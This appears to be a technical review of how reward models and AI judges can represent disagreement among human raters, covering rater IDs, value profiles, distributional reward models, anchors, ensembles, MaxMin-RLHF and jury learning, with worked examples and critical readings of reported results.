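A rater ID is an arbitrary label, so it helps only if the model learns during training how that rater tends to judge. Adding IDs made the predictions of Fleisig and colleagues' model worse, and they suggest that the model made better use of meaningful text than of arbitrary labels. An earlier system with a different design had reached an error of 0.61 on the same data using demographics and IDs, so the data did contain useful information about individual raters.

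Three facts about a rater (race, use of social media and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem) were enough to match the error of 0.79 achieved with the full set of demographics. Some models given a single fact did worse than the model given only the comment, such as the one given gender, which had an error of 1.0. A model can ignore a fact that doesn't help, so small differences between these figures may be due to chance in training.

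### Predicting the group that a comment targets

Fleisig and colleagues built their system for cases where most raters find a comment harmless but the people it targets don't. It works in three steps:

1. A second language model reads the comment and writes down which groups it might harm, such as Hispanic people.
2. The system searches the raters' descriptions for members of those groups.
3. The first model predicts each member's rating, and the system averages the predictions.

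The second model identified exactly the right groups for 58 of 100 comments the researchers had labelled by hand, and at least some of the right groups for 81. Predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. For individual members' ratings, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73. On comments that the targeted group itself found offensive, the system's average error was still 0.80.

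Belonging to a small group didn't always make a rater harder to predict. Non-binary and Native American raters were among the best predicted, with errors below 0.66, while transgender raters were among the worst, with errors above 1.24. Liberals and political independents were also among the worst predicted. That is hard to reconcile with an overall error of about 0.7, because these two groups probably weren't rare among American raters.

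### When a profile only identifies the rater

If demographics improve a model's predictions, the model may have learned how groups differ, or it may only be recognising individual raters. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. The model received the text alone, or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

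When the model predicted how raters from its training data would judge new texts, adding their demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding rater IDs improved them much more, and using demographics as well as IDs made no substantial difference. The model had only about 30 to 35 training ratings from each person on four of the tasks, and about 240 on the safety task.

For raters who weren't in the training data, neither IDs nor demographics meaningfully improved predictions. An ID the model hasn't seen can't help, but a real link between demographics and ratings should have carried over to new raters.

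Orlikowski and colleagues then returned to the familiar raters and compared those with a unique combination of characteristics to those with a common one. Demographics improved predictions most for the unique raters and gave no consistent benefit for the others. If the only Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree rates most tweets as intimate, a model can learn that about her without learning anything about Asian women. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly.

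Recognising individual raters may also explain part of Fleisig and colleagues' improvement. They split their data by comment, so most raters in the test would also have appeared in training, and over 91% of the distinct rater descriptions belonged to only one person. But recognition can't explain all of the improvement, because about 31 raters on average shared each possible combination of the three most useful facts.

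Learning about individual raters also improved predictions of how a group would divide. Orlikowski and colleagues separated texts that raters mostly agreed on from texts they disputed. For disputed texts, the predicted spread of ratings was closest to the real one when the model used rater IDs. On every task except offensiveness, these predictions became almost as accurate as those for agreed texts.

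### Summarising a record in words

An ID doesn't help predict a new rater's judgements, but a system can still learn about that person from some of their judgements. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on raters who hadn't appeared in training. One language model, the encoder, read a few of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers also trained decoders that received the ratings themselves, the person's demographics, or nothing about the person.

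To compare these, they measured how much each kind of information reduced the decoder's average loss on new ratings:

$$\text{usable information} = \text{average loss without it} - \text{average loss with it}$$

The loss is −log P, as in reward model training, but here P is the probability the decoder gave to the rating the person chose. In this invented example, each decoder's P is the same for all of the person's ratings.

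| Information about the rater | Probability of the actual rating | Loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Value profile | 65% | 0.431 | 0.262 |
| Past ratings | 70% | 0.357 | 0.336 |

Here the profile keeps 78% of the usable information in the ratings (0.262 / 0.336). On the four large datasets that Sorensen and colleagues used, the best profiles kept more than 70%. Past ratings were generally the most informative, followed by profiles and then demographics.

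Demographics added little on most datasets. The exception was a survey of Americans' opinions, where they beat value profiles because they included political affiliation. Another dataset came from the same source as Fleisig and colleagues' comments, and demographics helped little there with new raters. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' explanation, although Sorensen and colleagues had also simplified the ratings to two categories.

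One of the four large datasets contains moral judgements from the standpoint of particular values, rights and duties, and Sorensen and colleagues treated each of these as a separate rater. Such a rater is probably easier to summarise than a real person, because its judgements consistently reflect a single value, right or duty.

### How many kinds of rater are there?

Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones. They selected the set that best predicted people's known ratings from 100 candidate profiles, then assigned each person to the closest match. In data on the safety of chatbot conversations, two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information. One described people with a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other people sensitive to potential harm. Eight shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as a separate profile for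 each person.

In the opinion survey, the shared profiles largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the system wasn't given anyone's politics. In the safety data, each profile was almost equally common in every demographic group, so a demographic prompt would miss the main difference between those raters.

A few shared profiles can misrepresent atypical raters. For example, a rater who doesn't mind swearing but objects strongly to careless medical advice fits neither of the two safety profiles. Sorensen and colleagues found that the decoder's probabilities were accurate on average, but they leave to future work the question of which people are poorly represented by value profiles. They expect worse results for people whose values are hard to express in ordinary language.

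The encoder can also infer the wrong reason for a set of ratings. Someone who rates an answer about vaccines as harmful may distrust vaccines or object to misinformation about them. But people can read and correct their own written profiles, which they can't do with an ID. The profile's wording also affects predictions in sensible ways. Another language model, given two profiles and two predictions, matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

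### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters can also explain their judgements themselves. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained raters on pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. In one task, raters judged which answer was more helpful, and in the other, which was more harmless. They could choose the first answer, the second or "neutral". Each task had 21 raters, who each judged 100 pairs, and ten raters did both tasks.

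The software recorded clicks, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses while raters worked. Afterwards, raters watched a replay of their session and explained their judgements aloud. These explanations are more specific than a value profile, but raters may have partly invented their reasons after the fact.

He and colleagues set aside 40 of each rater's pairs as examples and tested predictions on the other 60. An AI judge saw one, two, four or eight of the rater's examples, then predicted whether the rater would have a preference and, if so, which answer they would choose. The researchers tested four kinds of example with four AI judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier), for 64 settings in all. The table shows accuracy averaged across judges and numbers of examples.

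| Content of the examples | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and activity logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgements, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Most of the benefit came from the first four examples, and going from four to eight made almost no difference.

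Spoken reasons helped most. In the setting that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received eight examples with reasons. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points over the same judge without examples.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Each is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.046 and p = 0.008), but the recommended setting had the highest harmlessness accuracy of all 64 settings. After a correction for 64 tests, only three settings improved significantly on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

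All four AI judges date from 2024 or 2025, so current models might do better. However, the newer of the two Claude models did worse on harmlessness, averaging 46.4% compared with 50.2% for the older one. This was the only statistically significant difference between any two judges on either task.

### Why activity logs often hurt

Adding logs to judgements lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points on harmlessness and 0.9 on helpfulness. Of the 35 settings that did no better than the same judge without examples, 25 included logs.

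The judges received the logs as long lists of events, with screen coordinates and times. A long pause in such a list is as ambiguous as a slow response. He and colleagues suggest that summaries, such as how long a rater spent on each answer or how often they reread it, might work better. Their result therefore doesn't rule out methods that use response times in a formula.

Raters do no extra work when their judgements are logged, but explaining those judgements takes time. Judging a pair took a rater about a minute, and explaining the judgement took around five more, so eight explained examples would add about 40 minutes per rater. A developer could ask that of a few dozen people in a safety audit, but hardly of every user of a chatbot.

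### Who was hard to predict

Averaged over all 64 settings, prediction accuracy for individual raters ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. Raters who disagreed with the others more often were harder to predict, with a correlation between disagreement rate and prediction accuracy of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness.

Raters who often chose "neutral" were also harder to predict, mainly on helpfulness. The correlation between how often a rater chose "neutral" and prediction accuracy was −0.89 on helpfulness and −0.27 on harmlessness. After He and colleagues controlled for neutral answers, raters who dissented more were still harder to predict, although on helpfulness this link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

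The −0.89 may be slightly exaggerated. Two helpfulness raters almost never chose "neutral", so He and colleagues had the system skip its first step for them and always predict a preference. This meant the system could not wrongly predict "neutral" for them, and both raters were among the four best predicted.

Without examples, AI judges have a strong tendency to pick a winner. On harmlessness, they chose "neutral" only 1% to 2% of the time, while people chose it 44% of the time. With examples, the judges chose it 10% to 20% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmlessness judgements matched one rater's only 18% of the time without examples, probably because that rater usually chose "neutral". With examples, they matched 63% of the time on average.

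A tendency to choose "neutral" seems to be a trait of the rater. Among the ten raters who did both tasks, those who chose it often on one usually did so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). However, how predictable a rater was on one task was only weakly correlated with how predictable they were on the other (0.18).

### Does the system recognise dissent?

He and colleagues also compared each judgement with the pair's consensus label, which was the answer that at least two of the three raters gave. The first accuracy figure for each task is calculated from their published results.

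| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that departed from the consensus | 20.2% | 23.3% |
| Accuracy when the rater agreed with the consensus | 52% | 58% |
| Accuracy when the rater departed from it | 36.7% | 36.0% |

A system that always predicts the consensus would be wrong about every judgement that departs from it, so He et al. regard their system's 36% accuracy on these judgements as evidence that it captures something about the individual rater. But random guessing would get a third of them right, so 36% is only slightly better.

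They also report that the system departed from the consensus more often when the rater did, by 12 points on harmlessness and 15 on helpfulness. When both departed, it gave the rater's actual answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, a rater can depart from the consensus only on pairs that divided the raters, and these were probably harder. An AI judge might stray from the consensus on such pairs whichever rater it was imitating.

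A better test of whether an AI judge learns about a particular rater is to give it someone else's examples. When He and colleagues did this, average accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness, and both drops were statistically significant. The judges had therefore learned something specific to each rater, but it added only three to four points. On helpfulness, this advantage was about four points with either one example or eight, although He and colleagues say that it grows with the number of examples.

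### Why guessing the commonest answer does about as well

If a rater chooses "neutral" 70% of the time, always guessing "neutral" will be right 70% of the time. He et al. compared their system with this strategy of always guessing a rater's most common answer. The system's average accuracy was 1.9 points lower on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant.

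The design of the examples probably contributed. Whenever possible, He and colleagues gave the AI judge equal numbers of "neutral" judgements and preferences. A rater who chose "neutral" 70% of the time and one who chose it 30% of the time would therefore both appear to choose it half the time. The examples could show when a rater chose "neutral", but they could not show how often, and the simple guess uses that frequency.

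The comparison also averages all 64 settings, including those with activity logs. The recommended setting scored about 8 points above the simple guess on harmlessness and 9 on helpfulness. He and colleagues don't report whether those differences are significant, and selecting the setting after seeing its results would again exaggerate its advantage.

Knowing a rater's most common choice can also help predict when they will disagree with others. If a rater usually chooses "neutral" and the other two raters prefer the first answer, guessing "neutral" will often be right. Correctly predicting a disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a system understands why the rater disagreed.

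### How high could accuracy go?

It's also unclear how much better any system could do, because He and colleagues didn't ask raters to judge the same pairs again later. The consensus label matched individual judgements 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness, but this isn't a realistic target because each rater's own answer helped decide the consensus. At least two of the three raters had to match it, so the figure couldn't have been below 67%. Judging by how often raters departed from the consensus, any two of them agreed on only about 60% of these pairs for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness.

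Repeat judgements would put limits on the best possible accuracy. Suppose that on every pair a rater has a 70% chance of giving one answer, 20% of giving another and 10% of giving the third. The rater will repeat an earlier answer 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. The best a system can do is to predict the likeliest answer each time, which will be right 70% of the time. In general, if r is the average rate at which raters repeat their own answers and c is the highest average accuracy any system could reach, then

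$$r \le c \le \sqrt{r}$$

This assumes that raters' tendencies don't change between the two occasions and that they don't remember their first answers. If raters repeated 60% of their answers, the ceiling would lie between 60% and 77%, and the 58.1% reached on harmlessness might already be close to it. If they repeated 90%, the ceiling would be at least 90%, and most of the errors would be due to the system.

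## How can a reward model represent a divided pool of raters?

A reward model can represent disagreement without predicting what each rater will say. Some methods need only the raters' choices, while others also need a record of which choices came from the same person, or facts about that person.

The smallest change is to train on the share of raters who chose each answer instead of on the majority's choice, which narrows the gap between the two scores when raters disagree. If only one person judged each pair, an AI model can estimate the share. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B choose between the two answers ten times, and turned the votes into a margin:

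$$m = \frac{|\text{votes for answer A} - 5|}{5}$$

The margin is the difference between the two answers' shares of ten votes by one AI model, so a 10–0 vote gives 1, a 9–1 vote gives 0.8 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. Training subtracts the margin from the score difference before calculating the usual loss, which pushes the two answers' scores further apart when the votes agree. For 150 test pairs, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. On the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63, a gain so small that it could be due to chance. The method will also miss a division among people if the AI model always votes the same way.

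A narrow gap between two answers' scores is also ambiguous, because raters may hardly care which answer they get, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. A chatbot can give either answer in the first case, but in the second it may need to ask the user which one they want.

### Giving each answer a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a spread of values for each answer. The spread represents how much the answer's value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging, rather than uncertainty from a lack of data, so it may stay wide even with more data.

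In the mean-and-variance version, each answer's values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. Training minimises −log P for the recorded choices, as it does for an ordinary reward model.

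In the admissions example, 80% of students prefer essay tips to information about the Pell Grant, 80% prefer deadlines to it, and all students prefer essay tips to deadlines. The Bradley–Terry model can't match these shares, but a mean-and-variance model can.

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Deadlines | 0 | 0.001 |
| Pell Grant information | −0.84 | 1 |

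With these figures, the formula gives essay tips and deadlines each an 80% chance of beating the grant, and essay tips a nearly 100% chance of beating deadlines. The grant's wide spread would alert a developer that students disagree about it, but its mean is still the lowest of the three because the comparisons don't measure how much the low-income students need it.

The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a fixed list of evenly spaced values and gives each value a probability, so unlike the bell curve, it can represent two separate camps of raters. To predict a choice between A and B, it adds up the probability of every combination in which A has the higher value, plus half the probability of a tie. Suppose A has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth 5, while B is always worth 2. The model predicts that 20% of raters will choose A.

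Neither version needs any information about raters, but both can still miss a small group's disagreement. The spread depends on how often the group dissents in the data, so a group that makes up 1% of raters will hardly widen it.

### Finding and using hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden context across a whole dataset with

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the answers' means}}{\text{variance of the answers' means} + \text{average variance within an answer}}$$

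An r² of 1 means that the answers explain all the variation in value, and a lower figure means that hidden context explains more of it. On the HH-RLHF comparisons, the mean-and-variance model's r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical model's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the mixture without information on which criterion each rater used. But the mean-and-variance model's r² on the combined data was the same as the categorical model's on the harmlessness data alone, so a single r² means little without a comparison.

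The spread can also change which answer ranks higher. One jailbreak prompt in the study asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose the harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is both helpful and harmful, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean. A risk-averse developer could instead compare the first percentile of each distribution, which is the value that 99% of the distribution exceeds. The first percentile is about −3.7 for the harmful answer and −0.7 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher.

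The table shows how this affected reward models trained on the combined data. The third column is the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Reward model | Score used | Preferred harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | First percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
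| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | First percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a spread didn't help by itself. When scored by their means, both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from scoring by the first percentile. Even then, the lowest rate of preferring harmful answers was 13.4%, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness, although that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

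Risk-averse scoring suits disagreements in which the dissenters fear harm, but it works against dissenters who have something to gain. The Pell Grant information is worth 0.4 to most students and 10 to the rest, yet a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation (2.32 and 3.84) has its first percentile at −6.6. A developer who used that percentile as the score would withhold the information, even though it harms no student.

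*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets with repeated human ratings and found that disagreement was often clustered or polarised, with separate camps like these, rather than just small variations around an average. It proposes a reward model whose distributions can have several peaks, and reports that several peaks appeared more often on examples where people disagreed more.

Developers could use any of these spreads to decide which answers a person should review. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend examining answers with a wide spread before releasing a system. But this review might miss many disputes, because the distributional models that Zhang and colleagues tested identified disputed pairs only modestly better than chance.

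### Why comparisons can't fix the mean and the spread

Suppose two answers have means of 1 and 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula predicts that 76% of raters will choose the one with the higher mean. The prediction stays the same if all four numbers double, or if both means shift by the same amount.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons can't rule out doubling the predicted scores and standard deviations for one prompt and not for another. A developer who flags every answer with a standard deviation above 2 could then flag the wrong prompts. Doubling every number in the dataset would be harmless for many purposes, since it would leave r² and the ranking of answers unchanged.

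Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which they call anchors. The labels record whether the answer's value reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, much like sorting answers into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding positions on a standard bell curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

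$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \qquad\qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

With two equations and two unknowns, each answer has exactly one solution. Here are two invented answers, with thresholds at −1 and 1.

| | Raters who call it at least normal | Raters who call it good | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| Answer B | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

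Raters comparing these answers would split evenly, so a comparison couldn't show that B is more divisive. The anchors show it because more people call B good and more call it bad.

Fang and colleagues train the reward model on the sum of the loss on the anchor labels and the loss on the comparisons. They tested this on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared each pair. After training on MultiPref, a small reward model chose the right answer on RewardBench, a standard test, 71.7% of the time with the Bradley–Terry formula and 73.2% with a mean and variance. Adding anchors raised this to between 78.4% and 82.1%. After training on HelpSteer3, it scored 79.4% with Bradley–Terry, 78.7% with a mean and variance, and between 79.9% and 83.8% with anchors.

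The anchored models may have made these gains mostly by learning better judgement from stronger systems, rather than by representing disagreement. Their anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, not from the raters, and none of the models without anchors received this extra information. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 59.3%, while a version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%.

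The source of the labels also affects what the spread means. The equations use the share of raters who would call an answer good, which one AI judge's label can't provide. If the judge shares the majority's view, its labels can pull the estimate towards that view and hide the minority's. Asking several raters to label each answer would avoid this but cost more. Fang and colleagues found that using half of the anchor labels gave nearly the same RewardBench accuracy as using all of them.

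Another test used the reward models to choose the best of several answers. Answers chosen by a low percentile scored higher on a separate reward model. Because that model also gives each answer a single score, the test can't show whether minorities were better served.

Another solution is to ask each rater for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that with only one comparison per rater, a developer can't tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how common each type of preference is. The developer has to record which two comparisons came from the same person.

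### Ensembles that vote like the raters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training an ensemble, a set of reward models that each score answers separately, so that the share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If each model counts as one vote for the answer it scores higher, a single model always produces a 100–0 split, while five models can match an 80–20 split exactly.

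In the admissions example, four models could rank essay tips first, deadlines second and the grant last, while a fifth could rank the grant first, essay tips second and deadlines last. Their votes would match the students' choices on all three pairs. In experiments on real preference data, small ensembles of weak reward models matched the observed shares better than any single deterministic model could. The models in each ensemble also ranked new answers differently from one another.

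The method needs several raters' votes on the same pair but not their identities, so an ensemble can show an 80–20 split without showing who is in the 20%. The same ensemble fits the votes whether the same two of ten raters always dissent or the dissenters change from pair to pair, so a model that often dissents needn't represent any real group of people. An ensemble with five equal votes also can't represent a 5% minority, because the closest shares it can produce are 0% and 20%.

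### Sorting raters into groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model can't fit groups with different preferences. They instead fit a separate reward model to each group, then train one language model to serve all the groups. To find groups of people with similar preferences, developers need to know which choices each rater made, though an anonymous ID is enough.

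Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the data, and 90% of it prefers answer A, compared with 10% of the majority. Overall, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of raters prefer A. A reward model that learns this share is wrong by 16 percentage points about the majority and by 64 about the minority. With two groups, the error for each group is the difference between their preference rates multiplied by the other group's share of the data.

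Chakraborty and colleagues prove a similar result for scores that are weighted sums of an answer's features. Let φ be the weights that fit the whole pool and φ_u the weights that fit group u, which provides a share η_u of the data. Then

$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}$$

where D limits the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. With more, it is the distance between group u and some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any group besides u. The bound therefore guarantees an error only for a group that stands out more than all the others. For a moderately unusual group, ε can be negative, and the bound says nothing. From this result they derive a minimum loss in value for the group when developers train a language model on the pooled scores. The loss grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.

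To find the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues alternate between assigning raters and fitting reward models:

1. Start with one reward model for each expected group.
2. Assign each rater to the model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
3. Retrain each model on the choices of its assigned raters, then return to step 2 until the models stop changing.

For example, if one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, their product is 0.224. If a second model gives the same choices probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is 0.108, so the rater joins the first group even though the second model predicts the third choice much better.

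The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance. If a pool contains groups of 60, 30 and 10 raters but the developer allows only two models, the ten raters will probably share a model with one of the larger groups. Even if they share it with the 30, they will make up only a quarter of that model's raters. The data must also include rater IDs, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that information about raters' identities or types is often missing.

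### Protecting the worst-off group

Once each group has a reward model, the language model can learn from all of them. At every step, the MaxMin method calculates the average score that each group's reward model gives to the current answers, and trains on the reward model with the lowest average. In the notation used earlier, it looks for the language model π that maximises

$$\min_u \left(\text{average reward for group } u\right) - \tau \times D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

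Chakraborty and colleagues tested the problem and the method on two groups of raters with different preferences, both simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as the group sizes became more unequal.

| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
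| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Accuracy for the minority fell below chance when the minority was still a third of the pool. This might not show in overall accuracy. The model trained on a 10:1 ratio would score about 69% overall on test data with that ratio, the same as the model trained on equal groups.

GPT-4 then compared each language model's answers with the starting model's, judging by the preferences of one group at a time. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin won 55% to 58% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 56% to 60% of those judged by the minority's. Language models trained with a single reward model, at a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, won 54% to 56% and 45% to 46% respectively.

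Some of that advantage may come from the training data, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the two reward models to a pool with equal numbers from each group. A single reward model trained on equal groups is therefore a fairer comparison. Its win rate for the second group was 52% to 54%, 2 to 8 points below MaxMin's. Each test used only 50 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance. The sorting method assigned every simulated rater correctly after four rounds, but this doesn't show that it would find a real group making up a tenth of the pool.

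Averages are also hard to compare between groups because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Suppose training favours the group with the lower average. If the first group's answers average 2 and the second's average 1, training helps the second group, but adding 3 to all of the second group's scores would make it help the first. Developers need to set a common baseline, such as by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. Even then, a one-point gain may matter more to one group than to another.

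Protecting the worst-off group doesn't always favour the people with most at stake. In the admissions example, this rule ranks essay tips above the Pell Grant. The rule also selects one compromise for everyone. Chua and colleagues point out that methods designed for diverse preferences can still discard acceptable alternatives if they end with a single target. A developer who has identified two groups could instead have the chatbot ask users which kind of answer they want.

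### Experts for demographic groups

If the data includes raters' demographics, a model can use them to apply what it learns from some raters to similar ones. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEM-MoE, a model with a small network, or expert, for each demographic group in the data. It predicts a person's rating from the text, the person's ID and their demographics. A gate uses these inputs to select two or three experts and combines their outputs.

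The gate learns which experts to use, and the experts don't correspond to fixed groups. Raters from a small group can therefore share experts with a larger group if treating them separately would barely reduce the total error. Xu and colleagues add loss terms that encourage experts to differ, but they acknowledge that the design doesn't explicitly represent combinations such as race and gender.

The model was compared with five others on data about toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and doctors' communication with patients. It had the lowest error for every demographic category on toxicity, and for nearly all on offensiveness and doctors' communication. On politeness, it tied with the best models for some categories. On safety, where demographics had little relation to the ratings, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

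The models could have achieved part of these results by recognizing individual raters, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' tests. On four of the datasets, 85% to 92% of raters appeared in both training and test data. The toxicity result is the most convincing, because the overlap there was only 40%.

Xu and colleagues also say that the model benefits from having enough ratings for each combination of demographics, but their results don't show a simple relationship between the number of ratings and performance. The model did well on the data on doctors' communication, which had only about 16 ratings per combination, and worse on the safety data, which had about 900.

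To fill gaps for small groups, the researchers had AI models generate ratings as members of those groups would. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the four models overall, but for politeness and doctors' communication, always guessing the dataset's average would have come closer to people's ratings. Adding AI-generated ratings to the training data improved predictions for offensiveness and safety but not for doctors' communication. A developer who lacks ratings from a small group therefore can't rely on an AI model to supply them.

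### Choosing whose predicted votes count

Developers who can predict how different raters would judge an item must still decide how to combine those predictions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system that predicts individual raters' judgements and lets the developer choose which kinds of people sit on an imaginary jury. The jurors' predicted votes decide the result.

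For example, suppose a comment attacks a group that makes up 10% of raters. Its members would rate the comment 4 for offensiveness, and everyone else would rate it 1. The average over all raters is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. If the developer gives the targeted group half the seats on a jury, the jury's average is 2.5. Each group's predicted rating is the same in both cases, but with the jury the developer openly decides how much weight the group should have. In a pooled reward model, the group has whatever weight it happened to have in the data. A moderation system can also send the comment to a person when two juries' averages are far apart.

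Giving a small group seats on the jury helps only if the system predicts its members' ratings well. If it has seen few of their ratings, it may predict that they would vote like everyone else, and then giving them half the seats will change nothing. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a version of jury learning was often second best but did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which had the most varied raters.

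Many existing datasets lack the information about annotators that jury learning needs. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, and found that its annotator records were too limited for the method. Without fuller records, researchers can't tell whether the dissenter in a 2–1 split belonged to a group with a different view of the post or had misread it.

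## How can a reward model learn each rater's preferences?

When the data records which choices came from the same person, a reward model can give each rater their own scores. Training a separate model for every rater would take far more comparisons than most people would ever make. Most methods therefore use everyone's choices to learn which features of an answer people care about, and a few choices from each rater to estimate how much that person cares about each feature. The score of answer a for rater u is then a weighted sum:

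$$r_u(a) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(a)$$

Here φ_k(a) is how strongly answer a shows feature k, and w_{u,k} is the weight that rater u gives to that feature. The features are the same for all raters, and only the weights differ.

In the washing-machine example, one answer recommends repairing the machine with a second-hand part and the other recommends buying a new one. Suppose only two features matter, with these invented figures.

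| Answer | Saves money | Saves effort | Score for a typical rater (weights 0.5 and 1) | Score for a rater on a low income (weights 1.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| New machine | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into a 62% chance that the typical rater chooses the new machine and a 97% chance that the low-income rater chooses the repair.

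### Learning the features and the weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, build such a model in three steps:

1. They train a language model to output several numbers for each answer instead of one score. These numbers are the features. Training also learns a set of weights for each rater, whom the data identifies only by an arbitrary ID.
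2. They freeze the features.
3. A new rater compares a few pairs of answers, and they fit that person's weights to the choices.

The researchers tried 8, 32 and 128 features. They did not specify what the features should represent, and a feature need not correspond to any named concept.

Once the features are fixed, the third step is easy because a rater's choice depends only on their weights and the differences between the two answers' features. The repair scores 3 higher on saving money and 2 lower on saving effort, so picking it is evidence that three times the rater's weight on saving money exceeds twice their weight on saving effort. Fitting the weights to several such choices is ordinary logistic regression.

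Barreto and colleagues also calculate how far the average loss in training can differ from the average loss over the whole population. For m raters who judge n pairs each, and ignoring smaller terms, their limit on the gap is

$$\text{gap} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

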